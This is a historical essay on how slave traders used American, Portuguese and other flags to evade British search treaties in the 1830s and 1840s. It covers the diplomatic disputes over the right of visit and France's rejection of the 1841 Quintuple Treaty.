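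Trist's despatches contain evidence on both sides. In January 1839 he urged Washington to send warships to Africa to stop slavers using the American flag, and said he was refusing to clear such ships without instructions. He also cut each ship's register in half when the ship was sold, and sent one half to Washington, so that the register couldn't be reused. But he had let the owner of the *Washington* keep the ship in return for its American papers, because he was sure a Cuban court would never convict. And when the captain of the *John H. Holland* claimed to have cut up his bill of sale in Africa before the captives came aboard, Trist knew that the document had stayed whole until the ship was safely back in Cuba.

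In 1840 the State Department sent Alexander Everett, a former minister to Spain, to Havana to investigate. Nobody prosecuted Trist, who remained consul until the new Whig administration replaced him in 1841. The State Department employed him again a few years later. Du Bois concluded that he had helped the trade "consciously or unconsciously" by issuing blank papers. Negligence, and a dislike of the British strong enough to affect his judgement, explain most of his conduct. The despatches contain no evidence that he took bribes, but Trist wrote them himself and would have had reason to leave it out.

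### Henry Wise at Rio de Janeiro

Brazil had outlawed the import of slaves, but dealers in Rio de Janeiro still openly sent ships to Africa. George Proffit, the American minister to Brazil, reported in 1844 that dealers carried on almost all the trade under the American flag and in American-built ships. Du Bois quotes a leading Brazilian slave merchant who complained that Americans pestered him to hire their vessels.

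Henry Wise replaced Proffit that year. He was a Virginia slaveholder who firmly defended slavery at home, but he was furious that slave dealers used his country's flag. He found that many of the ships were genuinely American. Dealers chartered them to take trade goods, food, equipment and spare crews to Africa, and some carried supplies up and down the coast. When the captives were ready, the American captain handed the ship over to the dealer, who had already agreed to buy it. A Brazilian or Portuguese crew sailed it home, and the Americans returned on another American vessel.

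This charter system was harder to prosecute than a false sale, because the owner could say that he had leased his ship for an ordinary cargo and did not know what the customer wanted it for. Wise warned American merchants in Rio that they would be helping the slave trade if they chartered ships to known dealers. He tried to have American captains and sailors arrested and sent home for trial, and he asked Washington for stronger laws. Congress received his despatches in 1845 with the US president's message *Slave trade, &c*, which drew attention to British capital in the trade as well as American ships.

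Early that year Wise had the *Porpoise*, an American brig under charter to a prominent slave dealer, seized at Rio. The Brazilian authorities objected to an American seizure in their harbour. The brig went back to the United States, where a jury in Maine acquitted its captain. Wise's quarrels with the Brazilian government grew worse, and he left in 1847 with the charter business still running. He had better information than any naval officer off Africa, but no power to stop a charter that appeared lawful.

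### The *Illinois* at Whydah

At sea, British officers had authority over ships under some flags and American officers over ships under others. Du Bois describes how the crew of the *Illinois*, a ship from Gloucester, Massachusetts, took advantage of this at Whydah, a slaving port in what is now Benin.

A British officer boarded the *Illinois* while it lay at anchor. It had American papers, so he left.

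Three days later the ship raised Spanish colours and sailed with captives aboard. An American warship that accepted those colours could now do nothing, because the United States had no search treaty with Spain. A British warship could have seized the ship under Britain's treaties with Spain.

The next morning the *Illinois* met a second British warship and raised the American flag again. If the ship really was American, the British officer had to let it go. But the captain of the *Illinois* did not trust the flag to protect him, and he ran the ship aground with the captives still on board.

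His fear was reasonable. If he had sold the *Illinois* to a Spaniard at Whydah, its American flag was false on the final morning and the British could lawfully have taken it. If the sale was a pretence, the ship was still American and its captain was a pirate under American law. An American warship sailing with the British one could have solved most of this problem, because one of the two would have had authority over the ship whatever its true nationality.

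American officers were wary of such cases too. Commander Page of the US Navy called on Trist in Havana and asked what he should do if a slaver flew the American flag and its crew later said they had raised it by mistake. Trist told him to seize any ship that had flown the flag and was carrying captives or slaving equipment, and to let the crew explain themselves to a court in the United States. Page doubted that the flag alone would justify detaining a ship.

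### From one flag to the next

Traders changed flags when treaties made the old ones dangerous. By 1839 the move from Spanish to Portuguese papers was nearly complete among the Cuban slavers that the British caught. Of the 37 vessels brought before the Anglo-Spanish court at Freetown that year, 30 had Portuguese passports and only two had Spanish ones. One had Danish papers and one had Tuscan papers. One trader had obtained Russian papers at Odessa.

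Slavers could easily get Portuguese papers. The Freetown judges traced 48 sets in 1839, including eighteen from the Cape Verde Islands, ten from Prince's Island off West Africa, six from Lisbon and one issued by the Portuguese consul-general in Baltimore. Most of the ships carrying these papers belonged to Cuban ports.

Portuguese papers were already losing their value before Parliament acted against Portuguese ships in August 1839. Because Portugal had granted Britain a right of search, a British officer could lawfully board a ship under the Portuguese flag and look for evidence of Spanish ownership. The judges had recently begun sending such ships to the Spanish court, which had harsher rules, whenever they could show that the owners were Spanish. But an officer had no right to search an American ship for this evidence.

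British officials in Havana counted the ships that left for Africa. Their lists, cited in *Blind Justice* (2017), show the change of flag:

| Year | Ships leaving Havana for Africa | Portuguese flag | American flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1838 | 71 | 41 | 20 |
| 1839 | 59 | 26 | 23 |

The American share rose from 28 to 39 per cent. Of the fifteen slavers from Havana that the mixed courts at Freetown condemned in 1840, seven had American colours, four Portuguese and four Spanish, according to Her Majesty's Commissioners' *Report of Mixed Courts at Sierra Leone for 1840*. Condemned ships are a poor sample of the trade because they exclude ships whose flag kept them out of court. The seven American-flagged ships also show that the flag sometimes failed to protect slavers after the judges began to look beyond the ships' papers.

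Portugal then signed a stricter treaty with Britain in July 1842 and introduced severe punishments for its own slave traders. Some crews responded by sailing without a flag or papers, or by throwing them overboard when a cruiser approached. A ship with no nationality had no government to object to its seizure. But a British court that condemned the ship usually had no power to punish a foreign crew, so the men aboard escaped a Portuguese prison even though the owner lost his ship. The Spanish flag became just as unattractive to slavers after Spain passed a tougher law in 1845.

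### What a flag was worth

A trader choosing a flag was in effect comparing costs. The expected cost of each flag was its price plus the chance of capture multiplied by the loss if the ship was captured:

expected cost = price of the flag + (chance of capture × loss on capture)

The American vice-consul in the Cape Verde Islands charged $500 for the *Washington*'s Portuguese papers. A Portuguese consular officer in the United States charged $1,500 a set. Trist heard that a complete "masquerade dress", apparently meaning Portuguese papers and the voyage to fetch them, cost about $2,000.

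American papers had no set price, but the case of the *Eliza Davidson* gives a rough estimate. If the ship was worth about $4,500, Teran paid $4,000 more than its value. The court took the price as evidence of a sale, but the extra money may also have paid for the registered owners' names and the protection of their flag. The estimate is uncertain because, by the captain's valuation, Teran paid nothing extra.

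The chance of capture varied greatly from place to place. During eight months of 1840, Denman's squadron blockaded the Gallinas, a slaving district south of Sierra Leone. Of the 21 ships that came to load there, the British captured fifteen, and five escaped, carrying 1,560 people. The crew of the remaining ship took it to Freetown and denounced it. Slavers lost about three-quarters of these ships, but the British watched few other parts of the coast so closely.

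In this example, Portuguese papers cost $2,000 and American papers cost $4,000. The other numbers are invented. Suppose a shipowner loses $20,000 if his ship and its trade goods are captured. His chance of losing them on the outward voyage is 50 per cent if the ship can be seized for its equipment alone, and 10 per cent if it cannot. Spanish papers cost him nothing extra.

| Flag | Before the Spanish treaty of 1835 | From then until August 1839 | After the Act of August 1839 |
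|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | **$2,000** | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Portuguese | $4,000 | **$4,000** | $12,000 |
| American | $6,000 | $6,000 | **$6,000** |

The cheapest flag, in bold, changes from Spanish to Portuguese to American because Britain made the first two worse choices. American papers never become cheaper or safer. In the last column, a trader could pay up to $8,000 for American papers before Spanish colours became the better choice, so a higher price alone would not have made him switch quickly.

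Real traders did not all change flags at once, partly because they risked fines or prison as well as the loss of the ship. The mixed court in Havana brought Spanish-flag slavers to the notice of local officials, who could impose heavy fines. A British court that condemned a Portuguese ship under the Act of 1839 let the crew go, so Portuguese papers could be worth buying even when they no longer saved the ship. Sailing without papers after 1842 likewise carried a high risk of losing the ship but a lower risk of prison. A trader could also use American papers on the outward voyage and none on the way home.

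## Checking whether a ship's flag was genuine

Between 1839 and 1841, British officers boarded a number of ships flying the American flag off West Africa. When the American government complained, the British government answered that its officers had been checking whether the ships were American, not searching American ships. A Spanish slaver flying the American flag was still Spanish, and Spain had agreed to British searches.

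Britain called this the right of visit. It meant boarding a ship under a foreign flag in peacetime and reading its papers, only to check that it was entitled to the flag. Lord Palmerston claimed the right as foreign secretary until his government fell at the end of August 1841, and his successor, Lord Aberdeen, maintained the claim in gentler language. Andrew Stevenson, the American minister in London, and Daniel Webster, who became secretary of state in 1841, both denied that the right existed.

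### The *Iago* and the *Hero*

Carlisle lists five ships whose boarding caused most of the anger: the *Douglass*, *Susan*, *Mary*, *Iago* and *Hero*. There were probably others. The American accounts came from captains and owners who wanted compensation, and Stevenson passed them on to Palmerston.

The *Iago* was the New Orleans schooner whose owner, according to the judges at Freetown, lived in Cuba. In the correspondence that Tyler sent to Congress, Stevenson says that Lieutenant Henry Seagram of the British brigantine *Termagant* boarded it on 21 February 1839, while Captain Adolphe Dupouy was on shore. Seagram moved the whole crew except the mate to his own ship. Somebody broke open the captain's trunk and took 116 gold doubloons, 54 dollars, a chronometer and a watch. Stevenson presented the theft as part of a British outrage, but the thieves seem to have been Dupouy's own men. Stevenson's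 own note records that Dupouy searched the sailors and found 114 of the doubloons on them. They said they had taken the money because they expected to be abandoned on shore and the schooner destroyed.

Seagram put the crew ashore and took Dupouy to Freetown, where the Anglo-Spanish court would not hear the case. Dupouy got his ship back on 30 March, 37 days after the boarding. Seagram had reported that the schooner was fitted out for slaving, and he may well have been right.

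The *Hero*, also of New Orleans, left Havana in June 1840 with mixed merchandise for Whydah. On 9 August the British brig *Lynx* made it anchor. By Stevenson's account, the boarding party broke open the hatches and searched the hold, and the British commander decided to send the schooner to Sierra Leone. He took off some of the crew and put aboard his own men, who helped themselves to the supplies. Then he changed his mind and let the schooner go. At Whydah the captain found much of the cargo damaged.

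The *Hero* was sailing from Havana to Whydah, a slaver's route, so the commander had some reason for suspicion. But by breaking open the hatches he could learn only what the ship was carrying. To check its nationality, he needed the papers in the captain's cabin. He had gone further than any British version of the right of visit allowed.

In another case the officer did not even claim to doubt the flag. Lieutenant Watson of the *Water Witch* found an African boy aboard the *Tigris*, of Massachusetts, and took his presence as proof of slave trading. He put a prize crew on the brig and sent it across the Atlantic for an American court to condemn. By choosing an American court, Watson treated the *Tigris* as an American ship, which he had no authority to seize. *The Diplomatic and Official Papers of Daniel Webster, While Secretary of State* (1848) records in its introduction that Aberdeen later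 admitted the wrong done to the *Tigris* and to another Massachusetts ship, the *Seamew*, and offered to compensate their owners.

### Palmerston's case for seeing the papers

Stevenson sent repeated complaints and got few answers. In May 1841 he raised the matter with Palmerston in person. Palmerston said he had ordered captains not to interfere with ships from countries that had signed no search treaty. But slavers of other nations kept using the American flag, and Britain could not enforce its treaties against them unless someone established which ships were really American. He said the evidence for that was a ship's papers, not its flag.

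Stevenson replied that this was the right of search, whether the British officer went aboard or ordered the American captain to bring him the papers. A foreigner would still be deciding whether American documents were genuine, and the United States would never allow that, "however limited or modified" the practice might be.

Palmerston put his case in writing on 27 August, the day before his government left office. *The Right of Search*, a January 1842 article in the London weekly *The Spectator*, quotes his remark that a merchantman could not escape search by "merely hoisting a piece of bunting" with American emblems on it. He argued that the flag protected only ships whose papers entitled them to fly it. An officer who suspected a ship of slaving therefore had to read its papers. He could search the ship if they showed that it belonged to a treaty state, but had to let it go if they showed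 that it was American, even if it was on its way to buy slaves.

This makes a good deal of sense. The Quarterly Review's *The United States and the Right of Search* said the search treaties covered slave ships belonging to the nations that had signed them. If the flag alone settled a ship's nationality, a Spanish slave trader could evade Spain's treaty with Britain just by buying an American flag.

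But Palmerston also claimed more than his argument supported. The Washington Globe's *The Right of Search Abandoned by Great Britain* (1842) quotes him as telling Stevenson that the American flag would exempt no ship from search, "whether American or not", unless it had the proper papers. On that wording, the British could search a genuinely American ship whose honest captain had lost its register.

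Stevenson thought Palmerston had contradicted himself. In 1839 Haiti had passed a law ordering its cruisers to seize slavers of any nation. Palmerston warned the Haitian government in January 1840 that in peacetime no state could search or detain ships "sailing under the flag of, and belonging to, another State" without that state's permission. This was not quite as conclusive as Stevenson claimed, because the words "and belonging to" leave room for Palmerston's later argument that a Spanish ship with American colours sails under the American flag but does not belong to the United States. Still, Palmerston had not told the Haitians that they could stop foreign ships to check whether they belonged to the state whose flag they flew.

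Stevenson's own position had a similar gap. When he demanded redress for the *Tigris* and three other ships in April 1841, he proved that they were American by producing their documents. He and Palmerston agreed that papers were good evidence of a ship's nationality, but disagreed about who could ask for them at sea.

### Aberdeen's orders to the boarding officer

Aberdeen's first note, in October 1841, gave up any claim to "visit and search" American ships in peacetime. He said the navy visited ships flying the American flag because it had good reason to think they were not American. He added that the British navy had always done this and that he believed every other navy did too. The Spectator objected that he had offered no evidence about other navies, and it could find no continental authority on international law who treated visiting and searching as different things.

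He set out the procedure more fully on 20 December in a note to Edward Everett, Stevenson's successor. Taken together, the two notes required the following:

1. The officer had to have good reason to suspect the ship before he visited it.
2. He could check only whether the ship was what its colours announced.
3. If it was American, he had to leave immediately, whether or not it was a slaver.
4. Before leaving, he had to offer to write on the ship's papers why he had doubted its nationality and how many minutes he had detained it. He needed the captain's consent to do so.
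5. His own ship had to enter the details in its log and send a full report to England at the first opportunity.

If a visit caused an American ship loss or injury, Britain promised "prompt and ample reparation".

These orders were an improvement. A captain with a note on his papers could prove that the visit had happened, and the Admiralty could check his account against the log and the report. An officer who had to keep track of how long a visit took was also less likely to spend a month taking the ship to Freetown.

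The promise of compensation was much vaguer than the terms of the Spanish treaty of 1817. Aberdeen named no sum, deadline or tribunal. American owners also had reason to doubt that payment would be prompt. Seagram had released the *Douglass* by the end of October 1839, but Stevenson was still waiting for an answer about it in June 1841.

The *Washington Globe* nevertheless declared that Britain had backed down. It read Aberdeen as claiming only the right to visit British ships and the ships of treaty states, which nobody denied. On that reading, boarding a real American ship by mistake was an act of aggression, and Britain was offering to pay for it.

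The newspaper went on to argue that if Britain had no right to interfere with American ships, an American captain did not have to stop when a British cruiser ordered him to, and merchant crews might need to resist. Aberdeen's published instructions did not deal with this possibility. If the captain refused to stop, the British officer had to give up or use force without yet knowing whether he was stopping a Spanish slaver or an honest American.

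### The American reply

Stevenson made his best argument in his last letter to Aberdeen, written as he was leaving London in October 1841. He asked Aberdeen to suppose that Britain had signed treaties letting its navy look for British seamen and deserters aboard other countries' ships. Some of those ships might hoist American colours to avoid the inspection. Britain could then say, as it did about slavers, that it had to board ships under the American flag to make its treaties work. Stevenson asked whether any independent country would put up with that.

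Aberdeen's reasoning about slavers is difficult to accept without also accepting it about sailors. He could say that his officers read only the ship's papers and then left, but those papers included the crew list, and an officer looking for British seamen would have started with it.

Stevenson was a Virginia slaveholder, and his critics suspected him of protecting slave traders. The Irish politician Daniel O'Connell had publicly called him a slave-breeder, and Stevenson had taken steps towards challenging him to a duel. The Spectator judged that fear of impressment influenced him at least as much as any sympathy for the slave trade. It also agreed with him that Britain was trying to take under another name what it had failed to get by treaty. Carlisle adds that Britain had taken the trouble to negotiate with Spain, Brazil and several small republics, and Americans noticed that it was prepared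 to do without a treaty with the United States.

British case law also posed a problem for Aberdeen. In *Le Louis*, Scott had considered the possibility that British ships would disguise themselves as foreign ones. An American newspaper piece in the Walt Whitman Archive quotes his answer with approval. Scott said that a state may make sure its own ships obey its laws, but it may not visit every apparently foreign ship to check for its own in disguise. The foreigner could reply that Britain had "no right to provide against that inconvenience by imposing a burthen upon his navigation".

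Aberdeen had a partial answer, since he wanted to visit only suspicious ships and Scott was talking about visiting all of them. But an honest ship that happened to look suspicious bore the same burden. The fraud argument is also strongest against those who commit the fraud. A Spaniard who flies American colours cannot complain when a British officer discovers the deception, but it does not follow that a real American has to stop and prove that he is not a Spaniard.

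The Quarterly Review compared the visit to a passport check. Americans travelling in Europe showed their passports at every frontier, it argued, so their ships should show their papers too. The Spectator replied that a traveller in France is under French law. On the open sea, the British officer had no equivalent law to enforce against an American.

The Treaty of Washington, signed in August 1842, did not settle the matter. The introduction to Webster's papers praises it for leaving "the metaphysics of the question" alone. President Tyler then gave Congress the impression that Britain had conceded something, and Aberdeen objected in a dispatch of 18 January 1843. He wrote that Britain did not claim to detain, visit or search ships that it knew or believed to be American. It would keep checking the flag of any ship it suspected, would not give up the right to do so, and would pay for mistakes.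 Tyler told the House of Representatives on 27 February that the United States denied that Britain had this right and did not need Britain to renounce it formally.

Webster set out the American position in a dispatch to Everett on 28 March, which Everett was to read to Aberdeen. He argued first that the law of nations recognised no separate right of visit, because a search begins when an armed officer stops a ship, comes aboard and demands the papers, even if it is called a visit.

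Webster's second argument was about compensation. Aberdeen said that the officer acted rightly if the ship proved to be Spanish and that Britain owed damages if it proved to be American. The officer's right to stop the ship therefore depended on something he could learn only after stopping it. An American captain, who knew that his ship was American, would be entitled to resist an officer who honestly believed he had the right to board.

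The first argument is stronger than the second. The law often lets an official act on reasonable suspicion and still requires payment if he is wrong. The United States accepted something like this for piracy. The Spectator's *Postscript* of 1 April 1843 reports that Tyler would allow a search when a navy suspected a ship of piracy, and a suspected pirate can also turn out to be an honest trader. But every state had long accepted the rule about pirates, and the United States had never accepted one about slavers. So the case against the visit rested on consent, as it had in *Le Louis*.

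The Spectator called the result a drawn game. Webster had stopped claiming that Britain had made a concession, and neither government had given up its principle.

### What the papers could reveal

Neither government's rule would have worked well, because some slavers had no valid American papers and others had a genuine register that named a false owner. The table compares what would probably have happened under different rules.

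| Rule | Honest American ship | Foreign slaver without valid papers | Foreign slaver with a genuine register |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flag settles the matter | Sails on | Escapes | Escapes |
| A British officer may read the papers that prove nationality | Loses a little time | Usually caught | Escapes |
| A British officer may search the whole ship | Loses more time, and perhaps some cargo | Caught | Sometimes caught |
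| An American officer makes the check | Loses time, but to its own navy | Caught, if a British ship is there to seize it | Sometimes caught |

Stevenson's rule, in the first row, spared honest ships entirely but exposed no fraudulent ones. Aberdeen's rule, in the second, missed the fraud that mattered most. Visiting officers had let the *Venus* go. They had also let the *Eliza Davidson* go, until Commander Denman examined its charter and cargo. Under Aberdeen's orders, he should have left once he had seen a valid American register.

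Boardings made the American flag less attractive for a time. The Mixed Courts at Sierra Leone reported for 1841 that, after many seizures of ships flying it, slavers seemed to think American papers were no longer worth the trouble and expense. More slavers were using Brazilian or Portuguese colours, or relying on speed. But ships like the *Eliza Davidson* had lost their protection because officers looked beyond the register. So the report is better evidence for the right of search, which Britain said it did not want from the United States, than for the right of visit.

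Requiring stronger grounds for suspicion would have spared more honest ships from being boarded, but it would not have helped an officer detect the misuse of a genuine register. Hansard records a speaker in the House of Lords proposing such a rule in 1858, after a new round of boardings. The modern law of the sea permits a similar check on a ship's flag.

The option in the last row of the table avoided the legal problem, because American officers could lawfully search American ships. But it required American warships, and there were very few off Africa. In 1840 a British and an American officer tried to make up for the shortage by agreeing that each navy could detain slavers under the other's flag, but President Van Buren's government disowned the agreement.

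The two governments could also have agreed on a limited right of search by treaty. Stevenson had ruled out every form of it in May 1841, yet in his October letter he accepted that mutual rights, with proper safeguards, might be compatible with national honour. The introduction to Webster's papers went further in 1848, calling a mutual right of search the most effective measure available. It added that the United States was no longer a weak naval power with an interest in exaggerating the immunity of neutral ships.

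### Ten detained ships

In 1850 an American inquiry looked into ten American-flagged ships that the British had detained. Nine of them proved to be slavers.

The finding against nine of the ten ships is good evidence that the officers who detained them knew what they were looking for. Many American ships traded lawfully with Africa, so if British captains had been picking ships at random, or using the slave trade as an excuse to disrupt American commerce, more than one of the ten should have been innocent. The finding also came from the government that had been complaining, which had no reason to favour the Royal Navy. But ten is a small sample, and two different verdicts would have lowered the proportion from 90 per cent to 70.

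The inquiry does not show how many slavers the British missed. In a hypothetical example, 100 ships under the American flag visit each of two stretches of coast. Only the figures of ten detained ships and nine slavers among them are real.

| | First coast | Second coast |
|---|---|---|
| Slavers among the 100 ships | 12 | 60 |
| Ships detained | 10 | 10 |
| Slavers among those detained | 9 | 9 |
| Slavers never detained | 3 | 51 |
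| Share of slavers caught | 75% | 15% |

Nine out of ten detained ships are slavers on both coasts, but the American flag gives slavers little protection on the first coast and protects nearly all of them on the second. Telling the two coasts apart would require a count of the slavers that sailed past, which a list of detained ships doesn't include.

The list also leaves out ships that officers boarded and quickly released. Suppose the British had visited 40 other ships, read their papers and left. If all 40 were honest, then 41 of the 50 visits would have been to innocent ships, even though nine of the ten detentions were justified. But some of the 40 might have been slavers with good papers, as the *Venus* was. Aberdeen and Webster had been arguing about brief visits of this kind, which the inquiry's figure does not cover.

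## France's refusal to ratify the five-power treaty of 1841

On 20 December 1841 Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia signed the Quintuple Treaty in London, which let their navies search one another's merchant ships for evidence of slave trading. France had helped propose it, and British warships had been searching French ships for ten years under the conventions of 1831 and 1833. But within weeks the Chamber of Deputies, the elected house of the French parliament, turned against the treaty, and the French government never ratified it.

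### What the treaty allowed

Under Article 2 of the treaty, an authorised warship "may search every merchant vessel" of another signatory that it suspected, on reasonable grounds, of slaving or of being fitted out for it. It could then detain the ship and send it for trial. Some accounts wrongly say that officers could check only a ship's papers. The Belgian parliament printed the treaty's text in the Chambre des Représentants' *Convention conclue avec l'Autriche, la Grande-Bretagne, la Prusse et la Russie* when Belgium joined in 1848.

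The mistake may come from the French word for search. Article 2 uses "search" in English and *visiter* in French, and French politicians called the whole power the *droit de visite*. This translates literally as "right of visit", the name of the much narrower power that Britain was claiming over ships flying the American flag. Lord Aberdeen's note on the rules for those visits happens to have the same date as the treaty.

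A British captain who wanted to search Prussian ships had to go through several steps:

1. Britain gave Prussia the names of his ship and its commander, and Prussia issued a warrant for that ship. He had to be at least a lieutenant, unless he had taken over the command because of a death or something similar.
2. If the suspect was sailing with a Prussian warship, he had to report his suspicions to its commander, who alone could make the search.
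3. If he detained the ship, he sent it to a port that Prussia had chosen for the purpose. A Prussian court tried the ship and its crew under Prussian law.
4. If the court found that he had acted without good cause or abused his power, he owed the owners damages. His government had to pay within six months if the court sat in Europe, and within a year if it sat elsewhere.

The equipment clause repeated the list in the French convention of 1833 almost unchanged, adding surplus matting. If a ship carried any of the listed items, its owner could save the ship only with "clear and incontrovertible evidence" that the voyage was lawful, and he also had to show that he had needed the item for the voyage. Planks were on the list but were also an ordinary cargo, so the Belgian government wanted an explicit statement that Belgian ships carrying them would be treated like Prussian and Russian ones.

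Two of the changes mattered especially to France. The earlier conventions had allowed searches only in certain coastal zones, and a French ship could reach Martinique without entering any of them. The new treaty left out the Mediterranean but covered the Atlantic from 32 degrees north, roughly the latitude of Savannah, Georgia, to 45 degrees south, and the western Indian Ocean as far as India. Ships bound for nearly all of France's colonies outside the Mediterranean would have to cross these waters.

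The second change was in Article 3, which dropped the two-to-one limit of 1831 on the number of cruisers and let each government decide how many to send. Britain had by far the largest navy of the five, so France was giving up its main protection against British predominance.

### Why Britain wanted three powers with almost no slave trade

Austria, Prussia and Russia had few slave traders to catch, but traders from elsewhere could use their flags. Slave traders changed flags whenever a treaty made the old one dangerous, and one had already obtained Russian papers. Prussia gave up little by opening its merchant ships to search while slave traders were not using its flag. If Britain had waited until they were using it, it might have faced opposition from shipowners and officials who were making money from the trade.

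The first article fits this explanation. It required each government to forbid slave trading by its subjects, under its flag or with its subjects' capital, and declared that any ship attempting the trade lost the protection of its flag. Article 17 committed the signatories to invite the European maritime states that had no such treaty to join. According to the Belgian government, most of them had done so by 1848.

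Britain probably also hoped that an agreement among the great powers would press governments that still refused, above all the United States. Palmerston told a French diplomat that he would have liked to crown ten years' work with a general treaty. The three eastern governments had condemned the trade at the congresses of Vienna and Verona, so Britain and France could present the treaty as a way to carry out those governments' earlier promises, as its preamble does.

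### Guizot signs

The fullest French account is in François Guizot's *Mémoires pour servir à l'Histoire de mon temps (Tome 6)*. Guizot was foreign minister throughout the affair and wrote partly to defend himself, but he prints many letters from the time.

Britain and France sent Austria, Prussia and Russia a draft of the treaty in December 1838. By the time the three had accepted it, France had quarrelled with all four of its partners. In July 1840 the four agreed, without France, to force Mehemet Ali, the ruler of Egypt, whom France had been supporting, to give up most of Syria. Adolphe Thiers, the head of the French government, was prepared to go to war over it, but in October King Louis-Philippe replaced him with a cabinet that wanted peace, with Guizot in charge of foreign policy. While in office, Thiers had hesitated over the slave-trade treaty because he did not want to sign one treaty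 after another with governments that had treated France so badly.

Guizot supported the treaty but did not want to do Palmerston a favour. Palmerston pressed him to sign in the summer of 1841, just after telling voters in his constituency, Tiverton, that French troops in Algeria were killing peasants, carrying off women and children and burning crops. Guizot told the British diplomat Henry Bulwer that signing would cause him trouble with the French navy ministry and the newspapers. He added that Palmerston had not been friendly enough for him to accept embarrassment in Paris to give Palmerston a success in London.

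Palmerston's government fell a few weeks later. When Aberdeen asked about the treaty in October, Guizot agreed at once, and the French ambassador in London, the Comte de Sainte-Aulaire, signed it in December. *L'affaire du droit de visite et les élections générales de 1842*, a chapter in a history of Louis-Philippe's reign, describes the agitation that followed as unforeseen. Guizot had foreseen some of it in August but expected a passing annoyance.

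### The debate of January 1842

Each year the Chamber voted on a formal reply to the king's speech, and deputies criticised policy by proposing amendments to the reply. In January 1842 Adolphe Billault, an opposition deputy, proposed one attacking the new treaty and the two earlier conventions.

Almost every opposition group joined in. Thiers was in a slightly awkward position because he had been minister of commerce in 1833 and had not objected to that year's convention, but he now argued that France had traditionally defended neutral shipping against search. Admiral Lalande, whom the British navy respected, described French officers' dislike of the British power to search French ships, even though it was reciprocal and limited to suppressing the slave trade. The Marquis de Tracy was the only opposition speaker to defend the existing conventions as necessary for suppressing the trade.

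Guizot replied that states already let foreign warships search neutral vessels for contraband, meaning war supplies bound for an enemy. He said the conventions had only treated human beings as another kind of contraband and left the seas as free as before. The comparison was weak because the right to search for contraband existed only in wartime, and the deputies objected to searches in peacetime. His argument about France's reputation was better. France had asked three governments to accept the treaty and had agreed to changes they wanted, and it would now have to tell them it had changed its mind.

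The decisive opposition came from Guizot's own side. Jacques Lefebvre, a government supporter, proposed an amendment that approved of French help in suppressing the slave trade and expressed confidence that the government would protect French commerce and "the independence of our flag". Conservatives could vote for it to reject the treaty without bringing down the cabinet. According to Guizot, the Chamber passed the amendment almost unanimously.

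The vote did not legally bind the king, who had the power to ratify treaties. Guizot had insisted on this during the debate, but he also admitted that the Chamber's opinion would weigh heavily.

### How often the British had searched French ships

Guizot had his officials look for evidence of the abuses that deputies complained about. He found few recorded cases, though the records were poor and he wanted to show that the conventions had worked.

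| | British | French |
|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with authority to search, 1833–1842 | 152 | 120 |
| Ships of the other country searched off West Africa, 1838 | 5 | 8 |
| Ships of the other country searched off West Africa, 1839 | 11 | not recorded |

Over eleven years, French shipowners had made only seventeen formal complaints. They had obtained redress in five or six cases, and the other complaints had been groundless or dropped. Britain was also allowed up to twice as many cruisers as France and had stayed well below that limit.

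These figures make it hard to believe that British searches had seriously harmed French trade. Shipowners could still reasonably expect more searches under the new treaty, which would have covered a far larger area and set no limit on the number of British cruisers. But deputies who objected mainly to these changes could have opposed the new treaty alone, and Billault's amendment also attacked the old conventions.

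### From delay to refusal

Guizot decided not to risk the government over the treaty. Soon after the vote, he wrote to Sainte-Aulaire, the ambassador in London, that France could not ratify without "the most imminent danger". Aberdeen at first told Sainte-Aulaire that he regarded the treaty as ratified, because delay or refusal was inconceivable. Guizot pointed out that Sainte-Aulaire's authority to sign had expressly reserved the government's right to ratify or not.

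France then asked for changes. Britain refused, less because the changes were important than because accepting them would look like giving in to French hostility. The other four governments exchanged ratifications on 19 February, and the treaty came into force among them that day, according to the UK Parliament's *Treaty between Great Britain, Austria, France, Prussia, and Russia*. They left the formal record of the meeting open so that France could add its ratification later. This pleased Guizot, who wanted time.

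The general election of July 1842 did not help Guizot, because the new Chamber was just as hostile to search as the last one. In September he wrote to the French ambassador in Vienna that for France the treaty was dead. He wanted the other governments to close the record formally. As long as it stayed open, deputies could say that he was still planning to ratify, which would make it harder for him to defend the conventions of 1831 and 1833.

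The negotiators spent weeks deciding how France should refuse. Sir Robert Peel, the British prime minister, thought a refusal without reasons would sound dictatorial. But Aberdeen warned that if France gave its reasons to Europe, Britain would have to answer them. He said the French had been persuaded that the British were "abominable hypocrites" who used humanity as a cover for their schemes. Prince Metternich, the Austrian chancellor, suggested that France state its refusal in a note to Aberdeen, who would then inform the others. Sainte-Aulaire reported on 8 November that they had agreed to this, and the conference was to close the record without comment the next day.

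### Cass's pamphlet and protest

Lewis Cass, the American minister in Paris, had meanwhile been campaigning against the treaty. Early in 1842 he published a pamphlet on the right of search, signed only "An American". Like Stevenson, he argued that a visit was a search under another name. He also warned that the practice would revive impressment and that Britain was using the suppression of the slave trade to gain control of the seas.

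On 13 February Cass sent Guizot a formal protest, although Washington had not instructed him to do so. Aberdeen had claimed that Britain needed the right of visit to enforce its search treaties. Cass reasoned that once France ratified, the French navy and those of the other powers would have similar treaties to enforce, and any of them might claim to need the same power over American ships. He wanted an assurance that France would not do this, and he hinted that the United States would fight rather than submit.

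The treaty gave no such power. Article 2 covered only ships belonging to the signatories, and Article 17 invited only European states to join. Cass's complaint was really about the right of visit, which Britain claimed with or without the treaty. But he had noticed a real difficulty. A Prussian slaver flying American colours would still have been Prussian, so an officer could have cited the treaty as a reason to board a ship flying those colours and check whether it was Prussian.

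William Ouseley, a British diplomat who had served in Washington, published a reply to the pamphlet as "an Englishman". He defended Aberdeen's distinction between visit and search, and correctly argued that the treaty did not authorise searches of American ships. The distinction did little to ease American fears of impressment.

Guizot did not answer the protest until 26 May. He told Cass that France had not ratified the treaty, and that in any case it could bind only the states that had accepted it, so American rights were unaffected. This was legally correct, and it let him avoid taking sides between Britain and the United States on the right of visit. President Tyler had already approved of what Cass had done.

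### Why France refused

Cass's protest came too late to cause the refusal. The Chamber had voted in January, and Guizot had told London that he could not ratify before the British Parliament opened in early February. Cass wrote to him after that. The pamphlet may have given useful arguments to deputies who kept raising the subject later in the year, and an American protest made it easier to claim that France was defending the freedom of the seas. But the speakers whom Guizot describes in the January debate had their own reasons, and he does not mention Cass in his account of the refusal. He might have had reason to leave out a foreign diplomat's pressure, though he was willing to blame foreigners for the trouble, above all Palmerston.

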